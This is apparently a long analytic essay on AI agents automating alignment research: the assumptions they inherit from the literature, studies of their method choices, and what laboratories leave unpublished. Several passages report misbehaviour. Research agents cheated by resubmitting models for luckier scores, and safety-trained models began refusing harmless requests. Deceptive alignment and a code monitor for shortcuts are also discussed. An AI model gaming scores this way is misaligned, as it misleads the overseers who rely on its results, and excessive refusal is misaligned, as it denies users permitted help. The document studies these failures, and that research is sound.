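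Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, replies to Shah that coherence pushes agents towards pursuing goals, a weaker claim than the one he attacked. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* also accepts his logic but argues that he missed a connection between coherence and goals. The main question is how strong this push is in systems that people actually train, which no theorem about ideal agents can settle.

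Recent safety writing treats the assumption that agents maximise expected utility as open to question. *Math for AI safety* (2026) introduces mathematicians to agents as utility maximisers, but it asks why anyone should expect this and calls the need for unlimited computing power a serious drawback. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) reports broad agreement that agency involves more than maximising expected utility.

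The assumption may nevertheless persist in the field's vocabulary. Researchers typically describe deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in training to protect a different goal, as a mismatch between the utility function the model learned and the one people intended. The forum post *Contra "Strong Coherence"* suggests that such failure scenarios may still presuppose a coherent maximiser. A researcher, or an AAR, could reject the theorem and keep using concepts that depend on it.

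### Human preferences as the target

A second assumption is that an AI is aligned if it satisfies human preferences. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano and colleagues, 2017) gave this its most influential technical form. People compare pairs of outputs, a "reward model" learns to predict their choices, and the AI learns to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. The standard model of the person choosing is

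P(choose a over b) = σ( β [U(a) − U(b)] )

where U(a) is how much the person values output a, σ is the same function as in the DPO loss, and β is how reliably their choices follow their values. At β = 0 they choose at random.

For *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026), Smart, Ahmed and colleagues read 94 papers on aligning AI with human values. They report that 79% of the papers never define values, 82% use preferences as a stand-in for them, and 87% use some form of utility maximisation. However, they built their sample from papers citing four works on learning from human feedback, including Christiano and colleagues'. They concede that the 87% isn't surprising, because this technique has utility maximisation built in. The figures describe one research tradition well but probably overstate how common its assumptions are across the whole corpus.

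Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, the best-known critics here, argue that preferences are not basic, because people construct them from values and reasons, and that some values have no common scale. Someone deciding whether to emigrate may be unable to rank political freedom against material security. Reducing both to a single reward number ranks them anyway, and a system that maximises that number might steer the person towards a choice they haven't made. A preference also isn't acceptable merely because someone holds it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would instead align each system with standards suited to its role, such as those of a good assistant, and have everyone affected negotiate those standards.

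*Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that people form preferences partly through their interactions with AI, so a system could satisfy its users by changing what they want. *Position* (2026), a paper on aligning AI with human aspirations, also rejects preference matching but questions negotiation as an alternative, since parties with harmful values might agree on harmful standards.

The assumption is easiest to defend for narrow tasks. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that a single reward can work for buying groceries or solving maths homework, where people readily trade one consideration against another. Burns and colleagues go further in a 2023 paper quoted by Smart and colleagues. They assume that people can align a superhuman researcher model well enough to avoid catastrophe before settling what human values are. If so, an AAR that works on sycophancy doesn't need a theory of value, though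 it would need one to decide what a good outcome is for people who disagree.

An AAR's choice of method is weak evidence of whether it assumes that human preferences are the right target. DPO was designed for human preference data, and the DPO proposal for sycophancy uses the same σ formula. But the AAR used a rule to prefer replies that held to the first answer, with no human choices involved, so it adopted the mathematics without that assumption.

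### One system and one overseer

Alignment papers often study one AI and one person. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2016), an early formal source, describes a game in which a human and a robot both try to maximise the human's reward, which only the human knows at first. Andrew Critch and David Krueger argued in 2020 that researchers should pay more attention to situations with several people and several AI systems. *The Coming Crisis of Multi-Agent Misalignment* (2025) adds that alignment doesn't stay fixed once many agents interact.

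Two pricing agents can each do exactly what their owners want, and so pass a test of obedience, while together learning to keep prices high at their customers' expense. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose many AI systems, each following norms that people have agreed for it. They reject another possible answer, combining everyone's preferences into one function for one powerful AI, partly because optimising such a function is intractable.

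The main defence is that getting a system to follow one person's instructions has to come first, because a developer who can't do that can't get it to follow an agreement among thousands. Leike and colleagues made a related claim in 2018, quoted by Smart and colleagues, that their method was "agnostic to the ethical paradigm" as long as people could supply enough feedback. The defence works if failures between systems are caused by failures within them, but the case of the pricing agents suggests that some aren't.

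It is unclear how widely papers assume that values are individual rather than collective. Smart and colleagues report that most of the papers they reviewed do, but their annotators agreed on this question barely more often than chance would predict (a kappa of 0.03, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

### From skew to error

It would be easy to infer that the literature is wrong because it is lopsided. Bayes' rule shows what that inference needs. If H is the claim that an assumption is sound and S is the observed skew towards it, then

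odds of H after seeing S = odds of H before × P(S | H) / P(S | not H)

If researchers tend to drop assumptions that fail, an assumption is more likely to be popular when it is true, so popularity is evidence of merit. If they use preferences because comparisons are cheap to collect, and would do so whether or not preferences are the right target, popularity is not evidence either way. Skew is evidence of error only if an assumption is more likely to be popular when it is false. That can happen, for instance if a false assumption makes papers easier to write, but a critic has to show it. Shah, Thornley, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues take the better approach of arguing against the assumptions directly.

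The argument from merit also has limits. Preference training turned language models into useful assistants. That success supports using it for this purpose, but it does not support a general theory of human values. The 82% in Smart and colleagues' sample comes to about 77 papers, but they build on the same few works, so they are not independent judgments.

Skew in the literature can still affect an AAR when the majority is right. Pretraining weights views roughly by how much text expresses them, so the model's prior could favor the majority view more strongly than the evidence justifies, even if its training data includes every critic.

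### A majority view or a blind spot

Researchers have considered alternatives to all three assumptions. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues list ten works from 2018 to 2023 that question parts of the preference-based approach, several by well-known alignment researchers. They also complain that the dominant practice does not yet reflect these debates.

To demonstrate a real blind spot, someone would need a specific missing idea, perhaps one from another field or one that alignment researchers came up with later. They would then have to search everything written before a given date, including forum comments, and find no statement of it. They would need to search by meaning rather than by term, since ethics researchers may have used the language of power or accountability to describe what safety researchers would call a multi-agent failure. Searching only safety papers would turn up apparent gaps that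 the ethics literature had already filled, and the missing ideas would be in the training data of a model trained on both.

An empty search result isn't enough to show that researchers have overlooked an important idea, because they leave out many ideas for good reason. An experiment could show that the missing idea matters if a method based on it solved a problem that existing methods had not. Researchers may also have considered the idea and dismissed it without writing anything down. Interviews could help rule that out, though people's memories of what they once thought of are not very reliable.

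An idea can also appear in essays but not in experiments. A reviewer could detect this by counting how many papers state an alternative and how many report a study designed around it. For sycophancy, that means comparing the number of papers that say a user's opinion can be legitimate evidence with the number of benchmarks that give credit for changing an answer when the user is right. This count is possible only when papers state what is being aligned and why, and many of the papers Dönmez and Falenska read do not.

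## What automated alignment researchers propose when they choose for themselves

The influence of this literature on an AI researcher's own proposals is easiest to see when nobody tells the AI which method to use. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) is a fuller version of the August study, with a more cautious title. It analyses 1,601 methods that the team's AARs proposed for ten alignment failures. On each failure, one training method dominated. Chen and colleagues say "the dominant literature" drove this, but they ran no experiment that separates the literature from several other likely causes.

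### How a run worked

The ten failures were sycophancy, deception, hallucination, power seeking, reward hacking, social bias, privacy violation, concealing uncertainty, jailbreaks (disguised harmful requests that a model should refuse) and prompt injection (instructions hidden in the data a model is processing). For each, Chen and colleagues picked an open model with two to seven billion parameters that had plenty of room to improve.

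At the start of a run, four "librarian" agents built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a shared survey. One covered general safety training, another the specific failure, a third its causes and measurement, and the fourth recent work on related problems. Five automated alignment researchers (AARs), all Claude Opus 4.8, then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. In each round, an AAR read the survey and a shared leaderboard, searched the web, ranked a few candidate methods, and wrote up its top choice as a short paper without results. A monitoring model checked the code for shortcuts, such as training on benchmark data. The AAR then trained the target model and posted the model's score and the code to a forum, where the other four could build on them.

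Only the AARs' favourite ideas became papers, so the 1,601 methods leave out every candidate that an AAR considered and ranked second. If a method is missing, the papers alone don't show whether the AARs ranked it low or never thought of it.

Each failure had three to five scored benchmarks. Under the geometric-mean rule, a method that closes 60%, 30% and 10% of the gap on three benchmarks scores about 26%, while one that closes 90%, 90% and 0% scores zero. The rule guards against methods that work on only one benchmark. When Chen and colleagues scored a prompt-injection team on a single benchmark, its best method closed 70.9% of the gap there, but −11.9% and 2.0% on two held-out benchmarks. The drawback is that the rule gives no credit to a method that fixes one kind of sycophancy and leaves the others unchanged, even if the method is based on a better explanation of that kind.

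Chen and colleagues also kept one benchmark per failure hidden from the AARs. On all ten failures, the top method on the leaderboard beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark, so the AARs hadn't merely fitted the visible tests. But each hidden benchmark had to test the same mechanism as the visible ones, so a good result on it is evidence that a method generalises, but not that people defined the failure well.

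### One training method per failure

For sycophancy, 98% of the methods trained the model on non-sycophantic answers it had generated itself. Chen and colleagues trace this approach to a 2023 paper by Jerry Wei and others on synthetic training data. For power seeking, 95% of the methods used preference optimisation, mostly DPO. For jailbreaks, the AARs combined safety fine-tuning with edits to the "refusal direction", a pattern in a model's internal activity that affects whether it refuses a request.

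The AARs' favourite method differed between failures, although the same model chose each time. They had something closer to a default for each topic than a single method for everything. We would expect this if they followed each topic's literature, but also if different failures need different treatment.

Proposals also varied within the dominant methods. In the sycophancy run, 74% of them used activation steering, which changes a model's behaviour by adding or removing a direction in its internal activity. The winning method steered a copy of the model away from the direction associated with sycophancy, then trained the original to match the copy's answers. Wei's plainer recipe was to train on simple templated examples. The 98% therefore reflects a broad approach that the AARs shared rather than one paper that they copied. The DPO proposal for sycophancy, which Chen and colleagues present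 as representative, seems to belong to the other 2%, unless they count it as self-generated because the model writes both replies.

### How much the proposals varied

To track variety during a run, Chen and colleagues sorted the proposals on each failure into seven to ten method families drawn from its literature. They then calculated the Shannon entropy of the proposals in a sliding window of 41:

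H = −Σ_i p_i log₂ p_i

where p_i is the share of proposals in family i. H is zero when every proposal belongs to one family, and reaches its maximum, log₂ K, when the proposals spread evenly over all K families. Dividing H by this maximum gives "evenness", which runs from 0 to 1 and allows comparisons between failures with different numbers of families.

Averaged over the ten runs, the evenness of proposals across the eight families stayed near 0.5 and drifted slightly downwards. That is an entropy of about 1.5 bits, equivalent to an even spread over about 2.8 families. On most failures the automated alignment researchers settled on one mechanism partway through, but on privacy violation, hallucination and reward hacking they kept exploring to the end.

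If one of eight families held 98% of the proposals, evenness would be 0.07 or lower, far below this average. Either sycophancy is an extreme case, or the families divide the proposals more finely than the training methods do. The AARs' apparent uniformity depends a good deal on who defines the categories.

The families also come from published work, so an idea with no precedent goes into the nearest family. Entropy measures how evenly AARs use known ideas, but it can't detect whether they overlook ideas that the published work also lacks.

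Chen and colleagues conclude that the exploratory phase is the productive one, since the AARs reached about 80% of their final score in the first quarter of a run. This is weak evidence, because the best score so far tends to rise fastest at the start even with random guessing, and evenness was barely higher early in a run than later.

### Why the AARs converged

The agents could have converged because of what the model learned in training, the survey they all read, the short training budget, or the merits of the methods.

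Results on sycophancy give some support for the merit of self-distillation, which here means training the model to match the output probabilities of a frozen copy of itself. Chen and colleagues repeated the sycophancy run with limits on the training method. With only ordinary fine-tuning, the AARs closed at most 4.5% of the gap using data they were free to construct, and 6.0% using public data. They reached 18.7% when they could add self-distillation, and 26.4% with no limits. Self-distillation therefore beats ordinary fine-tuning by a wide margin on this task, although each version had only one run and none tested preference optimisation on its own.

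However, the AARs can't have learned this from their own comparisons, because they tried almost nothing else. They proposed at least 150 methods on sycophancy, and only 2% of them, or about three in 150, were not self-distillation. If they picked self-distillation on merit, they judged it before they had any results, based on the survey or what they retained from training. Their choice could equally reflect sound technical judgement or habit.

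The AARs rarely proposed reinforcement learning, which Chen and colleagues attribute to the limit of half an hour of training on one GPU. But the budget was the same for every failure, so it doesn't explain why the AARs favoured self-distillation for sycophancy and DPO for power seeking.

The survey is harder to rule out. Chen and colleagues reran the sycophancy search with parts of the set-up removed, and compared the best scores after 150 methods:

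| What the AARs had | Gap closed |
| --- | --- |
| Survey, internet and forum | 23.3% |
| Survey and forum, no internet | 29.4% |
| Forum only | 20.7% |
| Survey and internet, no forum | 17.1% |

The evidence that the survey helps is that, with the internet off, the score fell from 29.4% with the survey to 20.7% without it. The AARs without a survey or internet scored only 2.6 points below those with the full set-up. The table also implies that removing the internet raised the score by six points, which is hard to believe. Each row is a single run, and Chen and colleagues found that repeating a condition changed the score by more than the gaps between rows.

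Even with many more runs, scores alone wouldn't show where the convergence came from. To find out, we would need the share of self-distillation among AARs that had neither the survey nor internet access, but Chen and colleagues don't break those runs down by method. A share still near 98% would mean that the weights were enough to produce the convergence, while a much lower share would point to the survey. Even a survey effect would partly be an effect of training, since the librarians are language models too and their weights influence which papers they look for.

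The forum alone could have caused some of the convergence. When one AAR does well, the other four see its score and can build on its code, so all five can end up using the same method even if they had little in common at the start.

The AARs switched methods for two failures, jailbreaks and concealing uncertainty. In both cases they began with ordinary fine-tuning and moved to preference optimisation around the middle of the run, once it was scoring better. So experimental results can outweigh an initial preference. But some AAR had to propose preference optimisation before anyone could see that it worked, and it is the best-known alternative to fine-tuning. These cases therefore show AARs coming to favour a method they had ranked low, rather than finding one they had been unable to think of.

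AARs can propose less conventional methods when prompted to, since a filter that rejected familiar ideas raised the novelty of the winning methods. But when Chen and colleagues started five AARs on five different human ideas for jailbreaks, the extra diversity disappeared within about 20 methods.

### How human researchers compare

Human specialists also make conventional proposals. Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 people with experience in technical AI safety, and had Claude models rate the novelty of these ideas and the AARs' methods on a scale from 1 to 100. On sycophancy, the human ideas scored 36 and the winning AAR method scored 39. On power seeking, the scores were 41 and 42. By this measure, the AARs' proposals were about as close to existing work as those of people who had published on the same failures. However, the Claude models may judge novelty much as the AARs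 do.

The best human and AAR proposals on deception agree on the training method and on the diagnosis that the model knows the fact but pressure changes what it reports. They also cite the same two papers, one on consistency training and one on using synthetic data to reduce sycophancy. The shared literature is one possible reason for the agreement. Another is that the benchmark defines lying as contradicting one's own stated belief under pressure, so its definition already includes the diagnosis. The human proposal isn't entirely independent evidence either, because the rules let participants use AI assistants to search for papers and write up their ideas.

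This comparison comes closer to measuring framings than any of the counts do, because the counts group proposals by method rather than by diagnosis. Each of the 1,601 papers has a section on why the failure arises, so someone could group those sections by diagnosis and count how many diagnoses appear. Papers on sycophancy, for example, could be grouped by whether they attribute it to rewarding agreement, to missing knowledge or to a stray cue in the prompt. Without that analysis, the study is good evidence that AARs favour particular methods, but only indirect evidence about their framings.

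### Convergence before any results

An earlier experiment gives better evidence that the weights alone can narrow the search. In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, set nine agents built on Claude Opus 4.6 to work on weak-to-strong supervision. Here a weak model stands in for human supervisors and a stronger one for an AI that is smarter than they are. The agents had to train the strong model using only the weak one's labels, and their score was the performance gap recovered:

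PGR = (trained student − weak teacher) / (student trained on correct labels − weak teacher)

Two of the human researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, but they could submit to the test set as often as they liked, which inflates such scores. One of the agents' leading ideas later produced no clear improvement on a production model.

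Wen and colleagues gave each of nine agents a different, deliberately vague starting point, such as using interpretability tools or reweighting the data. They also ran nine agents without assigned directions. These concentrated on a few approaches, such as self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions. Wen and colleagues call this "entropy collapse". It reduced the undirected agents' progress, but Anthropic's summary of the experiment, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), reports that they still scored almost three times the human baseline.

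The undirected agents could have copied one another through their shared forum, and they all had code for several published baselines. To avoid part of this problem, a side experiment during development had Claude write a large pool of specific research ideas before any experiments began. This pool was also heavily skewed towards self-training, and extra rounds of sampling and debate reduced the skew without removing it. No agent had yet seen a result or a leaderboard, which leaves the model's weights and the wording of the task as possible explanations. Wen and colleagues give no figures for this test and say that they didn't validate their development findings at full scale.

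Self-training and fine-tuning on selected data are general machine-learning techniques that long predate alignment research. The skew may therefore come from machine-learning papers and have little to do with the alignment corpus.

Several agents succeeded with assigned directions that Wen and colleagues had expected to fail. One method, Overlap Density, kept the half of the training examples whose weak labels best fitted the strong model's internal grouping of the data, and reached a PGR of 0.75. Wen and colleagues describe it as "alien", although its parts, such as comparing each example with its nearest neighbours, are standard. Because people had chosen the directions, this is evidence that agents can develop an idea that looks unpromising, but weaker evidence that they would have chosen it themselves.

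### Research questions without a score

The AARs had a numerical measure of their progress. Much of alignment research has no such measure, so an agent's first ideas may matter more there. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished conference papers. One concerned how the personas of language models are structured and controlled, and the other how to detect when a model for tabular data is given data unlike its training data. Each agent had six days and $3,000 of model usage. Researchers who had written the original papers then reviewed the results.

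Both expert reviewers noted that the agents' opening hypotheses resembled their own early approaches. The agents couldn't have copied these, because nobody had published them. The agents and the reviewers may have read the same literature, or any competent researcher may think of the same few approaches to this question.

Both agents did much worse after that. The persona agent planned about 42 hours of exploration over three methods, got some positive results from the first, and stopped exploring after five hours. The other agent tried six approaches, used small tests to reject all of them within 14 hours, and wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could exist, though it had more than 100 hours left. David Africa, who reviewed the persona paper, observed that the agent's hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one". The reviewers gave the papers 2 and 1 out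 of 6, both clear rejections.

AI reviewers repeatedly told the agents that their drafts weren't good enough, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. The jailbreak AARs, by contrast, switched methods when another one scored higher on the leaderboard. They could copy a better method from the leaderboard, but an agent that gets a bad review has to think of one itself. Feedback may be enough to correct the ranking of existing ideas without helping an agent produce new ones.

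Inheritance may not have caused these failures. Kirgis and colleagues disagree among themselves about whether the agents lacked creativity, reasoned poorly or became locked into their first beliefs. When they reran the second question with GPT-5.6 Sol, that agent spent most of its time trying different hypotheses and had used most of its budget before it tested one at scale. It also failed, but it didn't commit to a hypothesis as early. The study covers only two papers, the reviewers knew that an AI had written the work, and Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of their core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. The agents also had to produce a paper, which may have encouraged negative results.

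### Choosing what to measure

Chen and colleagues found that starting AARs from human ideas didn't raise their scores. Li, Jin and colleagues seem to contradict this in *Aligning Autoresearch* (October 2026), where they conclude that people still play a "pivotal role" when research agents form ideas. They tested this on benchmark creation, where the agent has to decide what is worth measuring and how to measure it.

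The agent, Muse Spark 1.1, built ten tasks for other research agents and revised them over ten rounds. A harder benchmark was better, provided that it passed checks for validity and feasibility. Li and colleagues varied how much direction a person gave:

| Human direction | Muse Spark 1.1 | Claude Opus 5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 90 | 98.0 |
| One sentence on what to measure | 84.4 | 83.1 |
| Detailed specification and chosen sources | 43.5 | 65.9 |

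These scores are from models attempting the finished tasks, so lower is better. The last two rows are for a benchmark on whether an author's rebuttal answers a reviewer's criticism. The first row comes from a single run in which the agent picked its own subject, so some of the difference may be due to the subject. The detailed condition also included a curated set of documents, which the agent may have needed more than the person's idea.

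Human direction probably mattered more in Li and colleagues' experiment because the agent had to choose what to measure, which is much closer to what the earlier sections call a framing. In the AAR study, people had defined the failures and chosen the benchmarks before any agent started, so a human idea could only suggest another way to raise the score. However, Li and colleagues studied benchmarks for research agents, and nobody has run the equivalent test on benchmarks for alignment failures.

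Some of the useful advice was also about how to build the tasks, rather than what to measure. On a third benchmark, about bugs that quietly degrade training, the agent had made little progress after five rounds, and Muse Spark still scored above 92. Li and colleagues then split the run into two branches. In one, a person gave the agent three instructions about task construction, such as using complete source files instead of excerpts, and Muse Spark's score fell to 64.2. Without the instructions, it fell only to 88.1.

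One of the agent's drafts may show the influence of its training text. The judging model flagged two tasks in it as classic programming mistakes documented on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, which the solvers had probably memorised. Muse Spark both wrote the tasks and attempted them. An agent that takes its problems from well-known text will tend to set questions that it and other models trained on similar text can already answer.

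## What laboratories know about alignment and have not published

An automated alignment researcher (AAR) trained on public text learns what alignment researchers chose to publish. Staff at the companies that train frontier models know more, because they have tuned alignment training on models that outsiders can't access and have seen ideas fail that nobody wrote up. An AAR that a company trained on its own records could therefore start from a different prior than one trained only on public text.

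### Kinds of unpublished knowledge

| Kind of knowledge | Could a model trained on public text infer it? | Could the laboratory train its own models on it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Production training recipes: the data, objectives and settings behind a released model | The outline, but few details | Yes, from code and configuration files |
| Failed attempts | Rarely | Yes, if someone kept the results |
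| Incident records, such as logs of an agent cheating | The type of incident, but not its frequency or what led up to it | Yes, though the logs might also teach the behaviour |
| Results on unreleased models | Only by extrapolating from older models | Yes |
| Tacit skill | Only through practice | Only once someone writes it down |

Some developers have published their training methods. Chen and colleagues note that the open Tülu 3 pipeline used roughly 300,000 pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and that Llama 2-Chat used over 1.4 million human comparisons. A model can infer from papers like these roughly what production training involves, but not which data a particular laboratory dropped because the data made its model worse at something else.

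Failed attempts are harder to infer, because a method that is missing from the literature may be untried or may have been tried and failed. Chen and colleagues published an unusually detailed record of failures from one of their larger runs, in which twelve AARs spent a week trying to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour at once in a 32-billion-parameter model. Of the 340 scored versions, 73 were rejected for failing a check for side effects, and 69 of those had started refusing more harmless requests. The version with the highest safety score, 48.0, was among those rejected, while the best version that passed scored 21.6. A model could guess from public writing that safety training sometimes causes excessive refusals, but probably not that 95% of the rejected versions would have this problem.

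Incident records are similar. It is public knowledge that research agents sometimes cheat, but the details matter for preventing it. Chen and colleagues confirmed cheating in 39 of their 1,601 methods, and in 26 of these the agent had resubmitted the same model, hoping for a luckier score. The counts and short excerpts they published from the agents' reasoning are enough to design a check against resubmission, but someone studying why agents cheat would want the full logs.

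Results on unreleased models may concern failures that outsiders have never seen. Chen and colleagues point out that some failures have no benchmark because they first appear in the most capable models, or were too minor in weaker ones to justify a test. They suggest training a forecaster to predict the next model generation's failures from the histories of earlier ones. A laboratory with detailed records of several generations would be much better placed than anyone else to build such a forecaster.

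Tacit skill includes sensing that a training run has gone wrong before the scores show it. AARs may make more of this skill available as text, because an agent writes down much of what a human researcher would keep in their head. Each AAR in the study kept a file of what it had tried and the resulting scores, and the monitor could read its reasoning. A company that runs thousands of such experiments builds up a record that includes the failures and that a model can learn from. It is not publicly known whether any company trains on such records. A company might choose not to because users might get a released model to repeat its secrets, but it could keep the model for internal use or supply the records as context instead.

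### What the companies publish

*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, 2024) counts 80 safety papers published by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI between January 2022 and July 2024. Of these, 39% were about making better use of human feedback and 24% were about interpretability. Only one involved deliberately building a misbehaving model to study. None dealt with the safety of several interacting AI systems, or with containing a model that its developer doesn't trust.

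These zeros are weak evidence of what the companies knew. The count excludes unpublished work and anything a company released outside of papers, which Delaney and colleagues call a potentially significant limitation. It also missed some published work. In a comment on a forum post about the study (Stein-Perlman 2024, *IAPS*), Arthur Conmy estimated that the study's data omitted about half of DeepMind's interpretability output from the period. Delaney and colleagues also expect secrecy to vary by topic, since a paper on interpretability reveals little that an attacker could use, while a paper on defeating safeguards may reveal a lot. The mix of published topics can therefore differ from the mix that companies work on.

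Google DeepMind seems to have tightened its publication rules after that. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, from interviews with seven current and former DeepMind scientists, that the company was vetting research papers more strictly, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Another summary of the same story, *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025), mentions a six-month embargo on certain papers and a requirement for several approvals. Three former scientists said the company was reluctant to release studies that might help competitors or expose weaknesses in its Gemini models.

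Both summaries depend on one newspaper's sources, most of them unnamed, but a researcher who left DeepMind a month earlier had made a similar complaint under his own name. In *Career Update*, Carlini (2025) wrote that getting papers approved had become considerably harder during his seven years there, and that he had published only by forcing his papers through approval. He works on machine learning security, so his experience may not be typical of alignment research.

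Current and former OpenAI employees give conflicting accounts of how much safety research the company publishes. *On closed-door AI safety research*, a LessWrong post that collects statements from laboratory staff, quotes the former employee Calvin French-Owen as saying that most of the company's safety work goes unpublished. Leo Gao, a researcher there, says that OpenAI publishes most of its research relevant to existential risk. Both could be right, because the safety work French-Owen described mostly dealt with practical problems such as hate speech, self-harm and prompt injection. Steven Adler, another former employee, says he met resistance on several projects that drew attention to existential risk.

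Before joining Anthropic, Carlini understood its practice to be publishing safety research and keeping quiet about how it trains its best models. Alignment training is both safety research and part of how those models are trained. Chen and colleagues' 2026 paper shows how such work can be partly disclosed. It gives an audit score for a released Claude model and describes the AARs' own methods at length, but in its comparison it mentions the company's "production alignment training" without explaining what that training involves.

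Developers also publish some internal results, sometimes late, in system cards, which describe a model's testing and risks. Fortune (2025) reported that Google had still not published a card for Gemini 2.5 Pro a week after a spokesperson called it "forthcoming", and that OpenAI's card for Deep Research had come out weeks late. A card can report how a finished model behaved in tests without mentioning the training ideas its developers abandoned.

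### Reasons for secrecy

Companies have commercial and security reasons to withhold research. Delaney and colleagues explain that a method for making a model safer can also make it more capable, so publishing it could help competitors, and sharing it with foreign governments could affect national security. DeepMind told the Financial Times that it remained committed to advancing AI research while balancing its competitive interests. Some work also goes unpublished because writing a paper takes time, and the LessWrong post suggests that much engineering work never seems original enough to write up.

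The same post uses the term "safety hoarding" for withholding important safety research for commercial gain. Its author argues that this leaves other companies' models less safe than they could be and leads outside researchers to duplicate work they can't see. The author calls parts of the post speculative and thinks harmless explanations, such as lack of time, probably account for most unpublished work. Carlini objects that nobody yet knows how to make these systems safe, so safety shouldn't be a competitive advantage. Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, the head of the AI company Iris.ai, told The Next Web that DeepMind's new rules marked the end of an era of openness.

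Security is a good reason to withhold a working attack on a released model, but not much of a reason to withhold a training method that had no effect. Failed attempts are still commercially valuable, because a competitor who learns of them can avoid repeating them. Many would probably stay private even under permissive publication rules, since nobody has a good reason to spend a week writing them up.

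Companies share some private information with each other. In March 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft signed an agreement through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to share information about threats, vulnerabilities and new capabilities. The LessWrong post found no sign that the agreement covers alignment techniques, but a former OpenAI employee told its author that breakthroughs spread informally, which may help laboratories near one another.

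### An AAR against Anthropic's own training

One experiment comes close to testing how much unpublished knowledge matters. Chen and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8 (a copy saved partway through training) and asked it to fix all ten alignment failures from their main study at once. Sonnet 5 scores slightly below the checkpoint on Epoch AI's capability index (156 against 158), so it stood in for a current model that has to align a stronger successor.

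Sonnet could create training data but couldn't change the training method. The experimenters scored its solutions with Petri, an automated audit in which one model invents adversarial scenarios and a judge rates the target's behaviour. They rejected any solution that made one of the failures significantly worse, made the model refuse more harmless requests, or made it more likely to notice it was being tested.

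In about 60 hours, Sonnet tried more than 50 solutions. The best used around 2,400 examples from simple templates and public datasets, less than a hundredth of the number of preference pairs in Tülu 3. This solution scored 65% on the audit, while the released Opus 4.8, which had Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. This is some evidence that simple public materials can do much to fix failures people already know how to measure.

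The two models differ in more than Anthropic's unpublished knowledge, so the remaining seven points do not measure the value of that knowledge alone. The checkpoint had already received supervised training on data relevant to alignment, so it contained some of Anthropic's expertise before Sonnet began. Anthropic also trained Sonnet, and it is not public whether it used internal research records to do so. But the released model's advantage may also come partly from more data and computing power, which are not secrets about alignment.

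Sonnet could change only the training data, not the objective, which probably held it back. In the sycophancy runs on a small model, the objective had mattered far more than the data. With more freedom, Sonnet might have closed the gap, or it might have found that its best ideas caused new side effects.

The score overstates the AAR's performance, because the AAR was optimising for Petri. In the main study, Petri served as an independent check after the AARs had optimised other benchmarks. Here, the winner was the solution with the highest Petri score out of more than 50, and the highest of many noisy scores tends to be too high. For example, if 50 solutions were equally good and each score had a random error with a standard deviation of two points, the top score would be about 4.5 points too high on average. The real gap could therefore be wider than seven points.

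The audit also covered only ten failures. Production training has to handle other problems too, and its effects have to last through whatever other training the model gets. Chen and colleagues didn't test whether their gains would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. If Anthropic's unpublished knowledge mostly helps with rare failures or with making the effects of training last, it would hardly show up in the audit's results.

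A cleaner experiment, which only a laboratory could do, would run the same AAR on the same checkpoint with and without the laboratory's internal records. It should compare the two versions' proposals as well as their scores on an audit that neither had optimised for.

### How publishing successes misleads a reader

Even an AAR that had read every alignment paper would get a distorted picture if researchers publish their successes more often than their failures. Let s be the true success rate of a method, a the share of successes that researchers publish and b the share of failures that they publish. Then

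published success rate = s·a / [s·a + (1 − s)·b]

Suppose, with invented numbers, that laboratories try method A 100 times and it works 20 times. They publish 80% of the successes and 5% of the failures, so the literature contains 16 successes and 4 failures. In the published results, the method works 80% of the time, when the true figure is 20%.

The distortion can also reverse the ranking of two methods. Suppose method B works 40 times out of 100, but the people who study it publish 32 of the 40 successes and 30 of the 60 failures. The success rate in the literature on B is then 52%. An AAR that learned from these papers would prefer A, although B works twice as often.

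A reader who knew a and b could correct for this, but no one can tell from publications how many failures went unpublished. The AAR could run its own tests instead. If it counts each published result on method A as one observation, it starts with 16 successes in 20 attempts. If 4 of its own first 20 attempts succeed, it still expects the method to work half the time, and after 100 attempts at the same success rate it expects 30%. An AAR with access to the laboratories' complete records would have expected 20% from the start. The outside AAR can run enough tests to correct its estimate if each takes half an hour on one GPU, but not if each requires retraining a frontier model.

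A list of winners can also mislead when each team optimises a single benchmark, as the prompt-injection team did. Chen and colleagues repeated that test on jailbreaks with three teams, which trained and scored 453 methods. The typical agent's best method closed 69%, 24% or 79% of the gap, depending on the benchmark, but the teams' overall winners barely improved average results on unseen benchmarks. A paper that reported only the winning scores would have appeared to show three successful defences against jailbreaks.

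Selective publication can also affect which problems a model treats as open. According to the LessWrong post, a former OpenAI policy researcher said it was much harder to publish a problem without a solution. If technical work faces the same pressure, the public record will underrepresent the problems that laboratories have found but can't yet solve, and those are the problems where an AAR would be most useful.

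It is less clear that internal records would give an AAR different framings. French-Owen's description suggests that OpenAI's records contain more about preventing particular harms, and less about power-seeking, than the forums do. Training on those records could change how much weight an AAR gives to each framing. But many laboratory researchers learned the field from the same public literature and have added to it, so an idea that never occurred to anyone writing in public may be missing from the private records too.

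## What the rest of the training data could add

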